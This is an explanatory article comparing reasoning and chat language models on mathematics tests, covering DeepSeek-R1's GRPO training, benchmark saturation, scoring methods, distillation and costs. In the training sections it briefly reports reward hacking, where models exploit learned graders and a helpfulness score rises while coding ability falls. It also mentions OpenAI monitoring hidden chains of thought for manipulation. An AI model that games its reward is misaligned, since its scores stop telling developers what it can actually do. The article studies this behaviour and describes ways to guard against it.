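# Reasoning models and chat models on mathematics: what longer thinking buys and what it costs

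## What separates a reasoning model from a chat model?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length before it gives an answer. A chat model answers almost at once, usually with a few lines of explanation. Both produce text one small piece at a time and may start from the same underlying network. The difference matters especially in mathematics, where one early slip can invalidate every step after it and a program can often check the final answer. Since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, reasoning models have scored far higher than chat models on mathematics tests. They also write far more text, which the user pays for. It is hard to tell from the test scores how much of the gain comes from the training and how much comes simply from the extra text.

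### From base model to chat model

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

A base model is a model trained only on this prediction task. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in English and Chinese. A base model continues the text it is given, so it may follow an exam problem with a solution or with more problems.

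Instruction tuning turns the base model into a chat model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the model to reproduce good responses to a collection of prompts. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For chat models, the reward usually comes from a second model trained on human raters' preferences.

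Guo and colleagues think the first of these steps can do harm in mathematics. People who write model answers tend to leave out the reflection and checking, so a model trained to imitate those answers learns what a finished solution looks like but not the work that led to it. A reasoning model can start from the same base model, but a large part of its training rewards correct final answers and mostly doesn't constrain how the model reaches them.

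### Why written steps help

A model runs its network once for each token it writes. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 74 billion operations per token. A 300-token solution therefore takes about 22 trillion operations, and a 10,000-token solution about 740 trillion. The longer solution uses the same network but more inference compute, which is the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model.

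The order of the computation matters as well as the amount. Each run of the model passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another before it produces the next token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit because every later run can read it. Working on paper helps a person multiply two four-digit numbers in much the same way.

Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought, and they are older than reasoning models. By 2022, researchers knew that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" could get an ordinary language model to write out intermediate steps and improve its results, so a chat model may also show some working. The newer training makes the chain longer and the model more likely to go back over what it has written. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, credits reinforcement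 learning with teaching the model to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the current one fails.

None of this makes extra text useful by itself. Ten thousand tokens of padding cost as much as ten thousand tokens of algebra.

### One problem, two styles

The following example is constructed, and no model wrote either answer. The problem is to find the sum of all real numbers x for which √(x + 7) = x − 5.

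In chat style, the answer might run:

> Squaring both sides gives x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25, so x² − 11x + 18 = 0. The roots of this quadratic add up to 11. The answer is 11.

In reasoning style:

> Squaring both sides gives x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25, so x² − 11x + 18 = 0. The roots add up to 11, so the answer looks like 11. Wait. Squaring can bring in roots that do not solve the original equation, so I need the roots themselves. The quadratic factors as (x − 2)(x − 9), which gives x = 2 or x = 9. At x = 2, the left side is √9 = 3 and the right side is 2 − 5 = −3, so 2 fails. At x = 9, the left side is √16 = 4 and the right side is 9 − 5 = 4, so 9 works. Only x = 9 counts, so the sum is 9, not 11.

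The algebra in the short answer is correct, but the answer leaves out a necessary check. A good chat model would probably get a problem this easy right, and a reasoning model can check its work and still be wrong, so the example shows only how the two kinds of answer differ in form.

Guo and colleagues print part of a real chain like this, from an early version of their model working on an equation with one square root inside another. The model squares both sides twice, gets a fourth-degree equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back to the original equation. Such chains run from hundreds to many thousands of tokens. Users may never see them. With o1, OpenAI hid the raw chain and showed a summary written by the model. Providers still bill the hidden thinking tokens as output.

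### The main releases

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. In the system card for the full o1, OpenAI (2024) attributed the models' reasoning to large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek (2025) published the model under the permissive MIT licence with a technical report, which is why so much research on reasoning models uses it. OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini on 31 January 2025, then o3 and o4-mini on 16 April. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) said it would merge the o-series with its general GPT models. GPT-5, released in August 2025, sent each question to a faster or slower model depending on its difficulty. On 3 September 2026, Buntz (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By then, OpenAI was selling one general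 model for mathematics, programming and office work. It has withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from ChatGPT. Scores for o1, R1 and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model of 2024, are therefore out of date, but they come from some of the best-documented comparisons available.

### The tests

Most of the evidence comes from six kinds of test. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer differ meaningfully.

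| Test | Problems | What the grader checks | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | About 8,500 school word problems, each needing two to eight arithmetic operations | A number | By September 2024 |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems at five levels, from the larger MATH collection | A number or expression | By late 2024 |
| AIME | Fifteen problems per paper, from a yearly exam for strong American high-school students | A whole number from 0 to 999 | During 2025 |
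| Omni-MATH | 4,428 competition problems, many at olympiad level | A final answer, in many possible forms | By 2026 |
| Olympiad proof problems | Problems of the kind set at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The whole written argument | By 2026 |
| FrontierMath | 338 original problems, from undergraduate to research level | A value that a short program returns | By September 2026 |

All of these except the proof problems have a final answer that can be compared with a reference. That makes grading easy and fairly objective, but a model can reach the right number by a faulty argument and still get full marks. Proofs need a human grader or a second model, unless they are written in a formal language that a program can check.

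Math tests have quickly become too easy to distinguish between the leading models. In September 2024, OpenAI said this had happened to GSM8K and MATH, and moved to AIME. Seven months later, it reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025. The model could run Python code, which makes that exam considerably easier, and OpenAI warned against comparing the score with those obtained without tools.

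FrontierMath was expected to remain difficult for longer than it did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026. Its successor, Claude Fable 5, reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 97.6% for the new model, which is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 Tier 4 problems that are not public.

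Some of that rise may come from repairs to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all problems. The update corrected twelve of Tier 4's original fifty problems and removed seven. Even if the early scores came from the faulty version, those nineteen problems cannot account for a climb from under 10% to nearly 98%. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to part of it, which matters when judging OpenAI's own scores.

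Problems from older tests have been on the internet for years, so a model may have seen them in training. Guo and colleagues removed every training text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question, about six million texts in mathematics alone. They concede that this does not catch paraphrases. The AIME has new problems each year, which gives some protection if the model's training ended before the exam.

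Small tests are also noisy. Only 43 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 belong to the easiest level, so a single failure lowers the score for that level by more than two percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that their model occasionally did slightly better on harder levels than on the easiest one, which they attributed partly to one or two geometry problems it had trouble solving.

### How to count a correct answer

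Models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Papers account for this in different ways, and the resulting scores can differ widely.

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, averaged over all problems. To estimate it, Guo and colleagues ran each AIME problem 64 times and took the share of correct attempts:

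pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of attempts, and pᵢ is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 otherwise. The average of pᵢ over the k attempts is the figure closest to what a user gets from asking once.

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has made n attempts at a problem and c of them were right, the standard estimate for that problem is

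pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. Pass@k can be very generous. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% on it and a pass@64 of about 99.9%. But somebody still has to pick out the correct attempt, and a user who could do that reliably might not need the model. Pass@k is better read as a measure of what lies within a model's reach.

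In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and the system returns the most frequent answer. Papers report the resulting accuracy as cons@64 when there are 64 samples. A correct answer with 40% of the votes wins if the wrong answers are scattered, but loses if half the attempts give the same wrong answer. OpenAI found that voting among 64 samples raised o1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 74.4% to 83.3%, and GPT-4o's from 9.3% to 13.4%.

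### Why comparisons need a matched pair

In those last figures, sixty-four attempts by GPT-4o fall far short of one attempt by o1. The gap may be due to o1's training, with the quantity of text hardly mattering, but the figures cannot establish this because OpenAI's announcement did not say which base model o1 was built from or how many tokens either model wrote.

When a paper compares a reasoning model with a chat model, the two usually differ in their base model, their later training, and the number of tokens they write per answer. A matched pair, which is either a reasoning model and a chat model trained from the same base or two modes of a single model, removes the first difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a matched pair, since both come from DeepSeek-V3-Base and use 37 billion parameters per token.

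The measured advantage of reasoning depends greatly on which chat model is used for comparison. Guo and colleagues report that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 at pass@1, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 39.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The advantage is therefore about 70 points over GPT-4o but about 41 over DeepSeek-V3. The difference between the two chat models accounts for nearly 30 points of the larger gap.

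A shared base also cancels out some hidden advantages. DeepSeek trained V3-Base on text from web pages and e-books, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They also say that the base had already been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning. Both models built on V3-Base could benefit from any advantage this text gave it.

R1 was trained differently from V3 and also writes longer answers, so the 41-point gap reflects the combined effect of both differences. Separating them would take another experiment, such as letting the chat model use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts and a vote. The test conditions also have to match. Guo and colleagues cut answers off at 32,768 tokens and gave R1 no tools, while Epoch AI lets a model run Python on FrontierMath and use up to a million tokens per problem, including both what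 it reads and writes.

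## How does training produce a model that reasons at length?

DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so R1's lead of about 41 points on AIME 2024 must come from how DeepSeek trained that model afterwards. DeepSeek published most of the training method in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* and in the long supplement to its *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because a program can verify the answers.

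DeepSeek first applied this to the base model with nothing else added, producing an experimental model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it then used to help build R1. Newer models have long since overtaken both, but their training algorithm, GRPO, is still widely used. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls it the workhorse of current training of this kind.

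### R1-Zero: a template and a checker

Because a base model only continues text, DeepSeek put each problem into a short template describing a conversation in which an assistant thinks through a problem and then answers it. The template specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer, but gives no advice on how to reason. DeepSeek also skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate good answers, because it suspected that human examples would narrow the range of approaches the model explored. R1-Zero was therefore given no human-written reasoning during this training, although its base model had already been trained on plenty of it from the web.

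The reward has two parts, both set by fixed rules. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A format reward encourages the model to keep its reasoning inside the tags. DeepSeek added the two with equal weight. The total does not depend on the length of the answer or the quality of the argument.

The supplement lists about 26,000 mathematics questions, from regional contests to international olympiads, as well as problems in programming, science and logic. It excludes proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

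DeepSeek did not use a neural network to grade these problems because a model in training can find answers that such a network overrates, which is known as reward hacking, and retraining the network takes more computation. The team did try scoring each step of a solution, but found that steps are hard to define, automatic checks are unreliable, and the scoring model was also vulnerable to reward hacking. It also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, but text has far more possible continuations than a board game. The team adds that these failures don't show that either method is unworkable.

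Each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each, so one step produced 512 graded answers. The full run of 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million.

### The objective

The algorithm that turns these grades into changes in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper by Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues. "Policy" is the usual word in reinforcement learning for the model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. In the form that *DeepSeek-R1* gives, training tries to increase

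J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ) − β·D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ) ]

where

ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ | q) / π_old(oᵢ | q)

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and E for the average over questions and over the answers sampled for them.
- q is a question, G is the number of answers per question (here 16), oᵢ is the i-th answer and rᵢ is its reward. The sum runs over all G answers.
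- π_θ(oᵢ | q) is the probability that the current model gives to answer oᵢ. π_old is the same probability for the copy of the model that wrote the answer. Their ratio ρᵢ starts at 1 and rises as the answer becomes more likely.
- Aᵢ is the advantage, which measures how much better answer i did than the rest of its group, in standard deviations.
- ε limits how much credit a single update can earn by changing an answer's probability.
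- π_ref is a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. D_KL measures how far the current model has moved from it, and β, set to 0.001, is the weight of that penalty.

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If an answer has a positive advantage, raising its probability increases the objective only until the ratio reaches 1 + ε. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability increases the objective only until the ratio falls to 1 − ε. This keeps a single batch of answers from changing the model too much.

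For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, a very loose limit. An answer could become eleven times as likely before the upper limit took effect. The lower limit never took effect because it was below zero, where a ratio of probabilities cannot go. Guo and colleagues report that smaller values of ε cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while larger ones risked instability.

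The penalty itself is estimated as

D_KL = π_ref/π_θ − log(π_ref/π_θ) − 1

with both probabilities taken at answer oᵢ. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

GRPO's main novelty is that it compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, so it doesn't need the second network used by the older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains that network to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. The network is usually about as large as the model itself, and predicting the reward is especially hard for long reasoning because the model may later retract what it has written so far.

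Using GRPO instead of PPO mostly saves money and effort. In the supplement's test of a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning.

### The advantage in numbers

Suppose k of the G answers are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. With 4 correct answers in 16, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. A correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. If all 16 answers follow the template, the format reward makes no difference, because it raises every reward by the same amount and subtracting the mean removes it.

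| Correct answers out of 16 | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | No signal |
| 1 | 0.242 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.242 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | No signal | – |

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so when a correct solution includes useless steps, training makes those steps more likely too. It also makes a good idea less likely when the answer containing it turns out wrong. The method relies on these errors averaging out over millions of answers.

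When all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to compare. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update from one question is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An evenly split group therefore has the strongest effect, other things being equal. A group with one correct answer has about half that effect, even though the correct answer itself has a very large advantage.

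If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a whole group agrees, and so teaches nothing about correctness, is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts is uninformative about 44% of the time, rising to about 85% if it solves the problem 1% of the time. Useful training problems are therefore neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained, and a problem that was useful early in training may become too easy later.

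Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. About 32% of groups of 16 attempts would provide no training signal. Groups of 64 would require four times as many samples per problem and lower this only to 17%, because the model solved 7.2% of the problems on every recorded attempt and 4.0% on none.

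A common remedy, used in a GRPO variant called DAPO, is to discard such groups and sample other problems until the batch is full. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for instance, describes mathematics training that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect answer. Generating the discarded answers still takes computation.

Researchers disagree about whether GRPO should divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call the division a bias because it gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves it out. By Bay and Yearick's formula, an evenly split group of 16 answers has about 4.3 times the effect of a group with one correct answer under Dr. GRPO, and 2.1 times under ordinary GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind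 of training, also treats the division as a flaw, on the grounds that evenly split questions carry the most information.

However, the extra weight may help on hard problems. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 problems. For the quarter that started out hardest, the average success rate reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. The simulation used a separate adjustable success rate for each problem instead of a language model, so it could not show how learning one problem affects another. Still, the result suggests that the choice depends partly on whether the developer cares more about average accuracy or about the hardest questions.

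### What happened during training

R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Majority voting brought it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scored 37.8%.

The answers also grew steadily longer, although training did not reward length. Guo and colleagues interpret this as the model learning that more thinking helps. If answers that include a check are right more often, GRPO makes checking more likely, which makes answers longer. At step 8,200, the team raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and average length jumped. Presumably the old limit had been cutting off some answers before they reached a result.

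The team also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. But longer answers contain more words of every kind, and the length limit was raised at about the same time as "wait" became common, so the counts alone don't show how much more checking the model did per page of text.

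Liu and colleagues attribute part of the lengthening to a bias in the training objective. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 therefore receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it is 1,000 tokens long, but only 0.000058 if it is 10,000 tokens long. As a result, training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, while favouring shorter answers among the correct ones.

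To test this, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, which also removes the division by length. Answers grew longer in both runs as the rewards rose. They kept growing with GRPO after the rewards began to improve more slowly, but levelled off with Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems.

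The bias is real, but how much it contributed to R1-Zero's longer answers is uncertain. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, and the experiment used a far smaller model than R1-Zero. Longer wrong answers alone could not have raised AIME accuracy by 62 points.

### What the method needs from its base model

DeepSeek had used GRPO before, with much smaller gains. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K. That model had already been instruction-tuned, a second network supplied its rewards, and its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. R1-Zero started from a much larger base model, used rule-based rewards and could write answers at least 32 times as long. With so many differences, the comparison cannot show which mattered most, but GRPO alone was clearly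 not enough.

The base model seems to be a large part of the explanation. According to the supplement, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME in early experiments, and they started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

Factors other than size also matter. The same document reports that Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the chat version of the same model. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained very little from reinforcement learning until they had trained it further on mathematical text.

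This makes sense because, given how the advantage works, the method can only strengthen solutions that the model already sometimes produces. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote phrases like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, so the habit did not originate in R1-Zero, though R1-Zero shows it more often.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages. The table shows how each stage changed the model's scores on AIME 2024, on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the quality of open-ended answers.

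| Stage | Defect it addresses | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | – | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on cold-start data | Reasoning that is hard to read | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| First reinforcement learning stage | Weaker reasoning after fine-tuning, mixed languages | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Rejection sampling and fine-tuning | Weak writing and general skills | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
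| Second reinforcement learning stage | Unhelpful or harmful answers | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The cold-start data consisted of thousands of worked examples. DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. R1 therefore tends to use "I" in its reasoning, where R1-Zero used "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek warns in the supplement that this style reflects its engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should. Fine-tuning on this small set also left the model nearly 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME.

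The first reinforcement learning stage recovered most of that loss. It used the same method as R1-Zero, plus a reward equal to the share of chain-of-thought words in the intended language. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores.

DeepSeek then used the improved model to produce a much larger training set through rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers to each question and the developers keep only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. Nearly half of the full set was mathematics, and the mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens each. The team then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned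 it on the full set.

The last stage combined rule-based rewards for reasoning with learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The learned models brought back the risk of reward hacking. In one experiment, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used the learned reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps.

The four-stage process added less than two points to R1-Zero's AIME score. On the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, R1 scored 78.8%, lower than R1-Zero's 88.1%. R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability, and the later stages mainly made the model usable as a general assistant.

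### Distillation into smaller models

Distillation means training one model on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected for R1. These models learned to predict the next token of the examples, as a base model does with web pages. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on them.

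The models did well for their size on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score, while the 7-billion version scored 55.5% and the 32-billion version 72.6%.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, more than 25 points below the distilled model of the same size. On the easier MATH-500, the gap was only 2.7 points (91.6% compared with 94.3%).

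One likely reason is that each distillation example carries more information. In reinforcement learning, the model gets feedback only on whether a whole answer was right. In distillation, it learns to imitate every token of a successful solution, and the 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. A small model can also learn from solutions that it would almost never have found by itself.

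The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, a model like R1 that must exist before anyone can copy it. In the supplement, DeepSeek accepts this and concludes that further progress may still require larger base models and more reinforcement learning. It did not use reinforcement learning on the distilled models it released, but says that adding it could improve them substantially.

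### What the training cost

DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia H800 chip.

| Part of the work | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The R1-Zero run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, or just over eight days. The base model cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), and turning it into a reasoning model added about 5% to that. The added cost covers chip rental but not salaries or preparatory experiments on older A100 chips.

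R1's low cost led to suspicion that DeepSeek had copied from other models. Scientific American recounts media reports that researchers at OpenAI believed R1 had learned from their models' outputs. DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 did not copy reasoning examples from OpenAI, although its base model was trained on web text, including any written by AI. The Qwen2-Math-7B experiment supports the claim that copying was unnecessary. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before o1 existed, so its training data could not have included o1's output. Reinforcement learning still raised its AIME score to nearly three times that of the chat version. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he could not be completely sure about R1 itself, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the training method was probably good enough without OpenAI's data.

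### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has said much less about how it trained o1. Its announcement credits large-scale reinforcement learning and reports that accuracy improved steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. It does not name the algorithm or say what the rewards were, which problems the model practised on, or what the training cost. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, infers that o1 tries out alternatives within its chain of thought rather than using a separate search program, but acknowledges that outsiders do not know exactly how o1 works.

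According to the announcement, OpenAI avoided training the chain of thought to follow company policy or to please users. The company wants to read the chain for warning signs, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and argues that this works only if the model is free to write its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI gave this as one reason for hiding the raw chain, along with user experience and competitive advantage.

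DeepSeek, by contrast, shows R1's reasoning to users. It shaped that reasoning for them through the conversational cold-start examples, the language reward, and a safety reward that scores the chain of thought together with the answer.

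## How much better do reasoning models do on mathematics tests?

On hard contests with numerical answers, reasoning models have typically scored 25 to 55 percentage points higher than comparable chat models. The gap is much smaller on easier tests, mainly because chat models already answer most of those questions correctly. The measured gap also depends on which chat model is used for comparison, how many attempts each model gets, whether it can run code, and whether its training data could have included the problems.

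### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The closest early comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which share a base model. The scores below are all for single attempts and come from the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. CNMO is the Chinese high-school olympiad. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but the table covers only its mathematics questions.

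| Test | V3 | R1 | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 40.6 | 67% |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 78.8 | 35.6 | 63% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 84.2 | 93.5 | 9.3 | 59% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 7.1 | 72% |

R1 gained almost six times as many points over V3 on AIME 2024 as on MATH-500. But V3 had fewer than ten points left to gain on MATH-500, and R1 made about 72% fewer errors than V3 there, a slightly larger reduction than on AIME. A small gain in points on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help with easy problems.

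The gap between V3 and R1 may understate the effect of reasoning training, because V3 had already learned from a reasoning model. In an analysis written almost a year after o1's release, Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an earlier version of R1, which was built on the older model DeepSeek-V2.5. The gap leaves out whatever V3 gained from that distillation.

Epoch AI also notes that DeepSeek trained R1 partly by supervised fine-tuning, which some people would not count as reasoning training. This matters less for the mathematics scores, because R1-Zero had no such fine-tuning and still beat V3 by 38.7 points on AIME 2024 and 44.9 points on the Chinese olympiad.

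### OpenAI's chat and reasoning models

OpenAI's comparisons show larger gaps, but the company has not said whether the models share a base model. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported single-attempt scores on AIME 2024 of 9.3% for GPT-4o, 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for o1. On the easier MATH collection, the three models scored 60.3%, 85.5% and 94.8%. OpenAI ran o1 with the maximum amount of thinking, which is also the most expensive way to run it.

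The chat model's scores are uncertain because the published figures differ. The text of the same announcement puts GPT-4o at 12% on AIME 2024, while the table at the end has 9.3%, a difference of less than one problem out of the year's 30. The disagreement is more serious on MATH, where DeepSeek's supplement lists GPT-4o at 74.6%, about 14 points higher than OpenAI's figure. The two companies may have used different problems, prompts or grading rules. o1's advantage on MATH is 34.5 points using OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o and 20.2 using DeepSeek's.

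OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives scores for newer reasoning and chat models on AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder contest for high-school students. None of the models could use tools, and the reasoning models ran at high effort.

| Model | Type | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Chat | 40.2 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Chat | 46.4 | 28.9 |
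| o3 | Reasoning | 88.9 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 92.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Reasoning | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 94.6 | 93.3 |

o3 beat GPT-4.1 by 42.5 points on AIME and 52.8 on HMMT. Epoch AI thinks o3 may well have been developed from GPT-4.1, which would make them a matched pair, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models that OpenAI sold to developers, also beat GPT-4.1, by about 39 points on AIME and 47 on HMMT. On this kind of problem, reasoning evidently made up for a large difference in size.

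Chat models had also improved, and the choice of chat model still matters a great deal. GPT-4o solved 2 of 15 problems (13%) on an AIME 2025 paper in DeepSeek's test, while GPT-4.1 scored 46.4% on AIME 2025.

### Single attempts, votes and tools

Some published scores come from one attempt and others from a vote among many attempts, and the choice can change which model looks better. The table gives both for AIME 2024. The figures for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 come from OpenAI, and the rest come from DeepSeek's supplement. The three models marked "distilled" are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on text written by R1.

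| Model | One attempt | Vote among 64 | Gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 4.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0 | 26.7 | 10.7 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 52.7 | 23.8 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 12.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion parameters | 55.5 | 83.3 | 27.8 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 83.3 | 10.7 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 8.9 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 | 6.9 |

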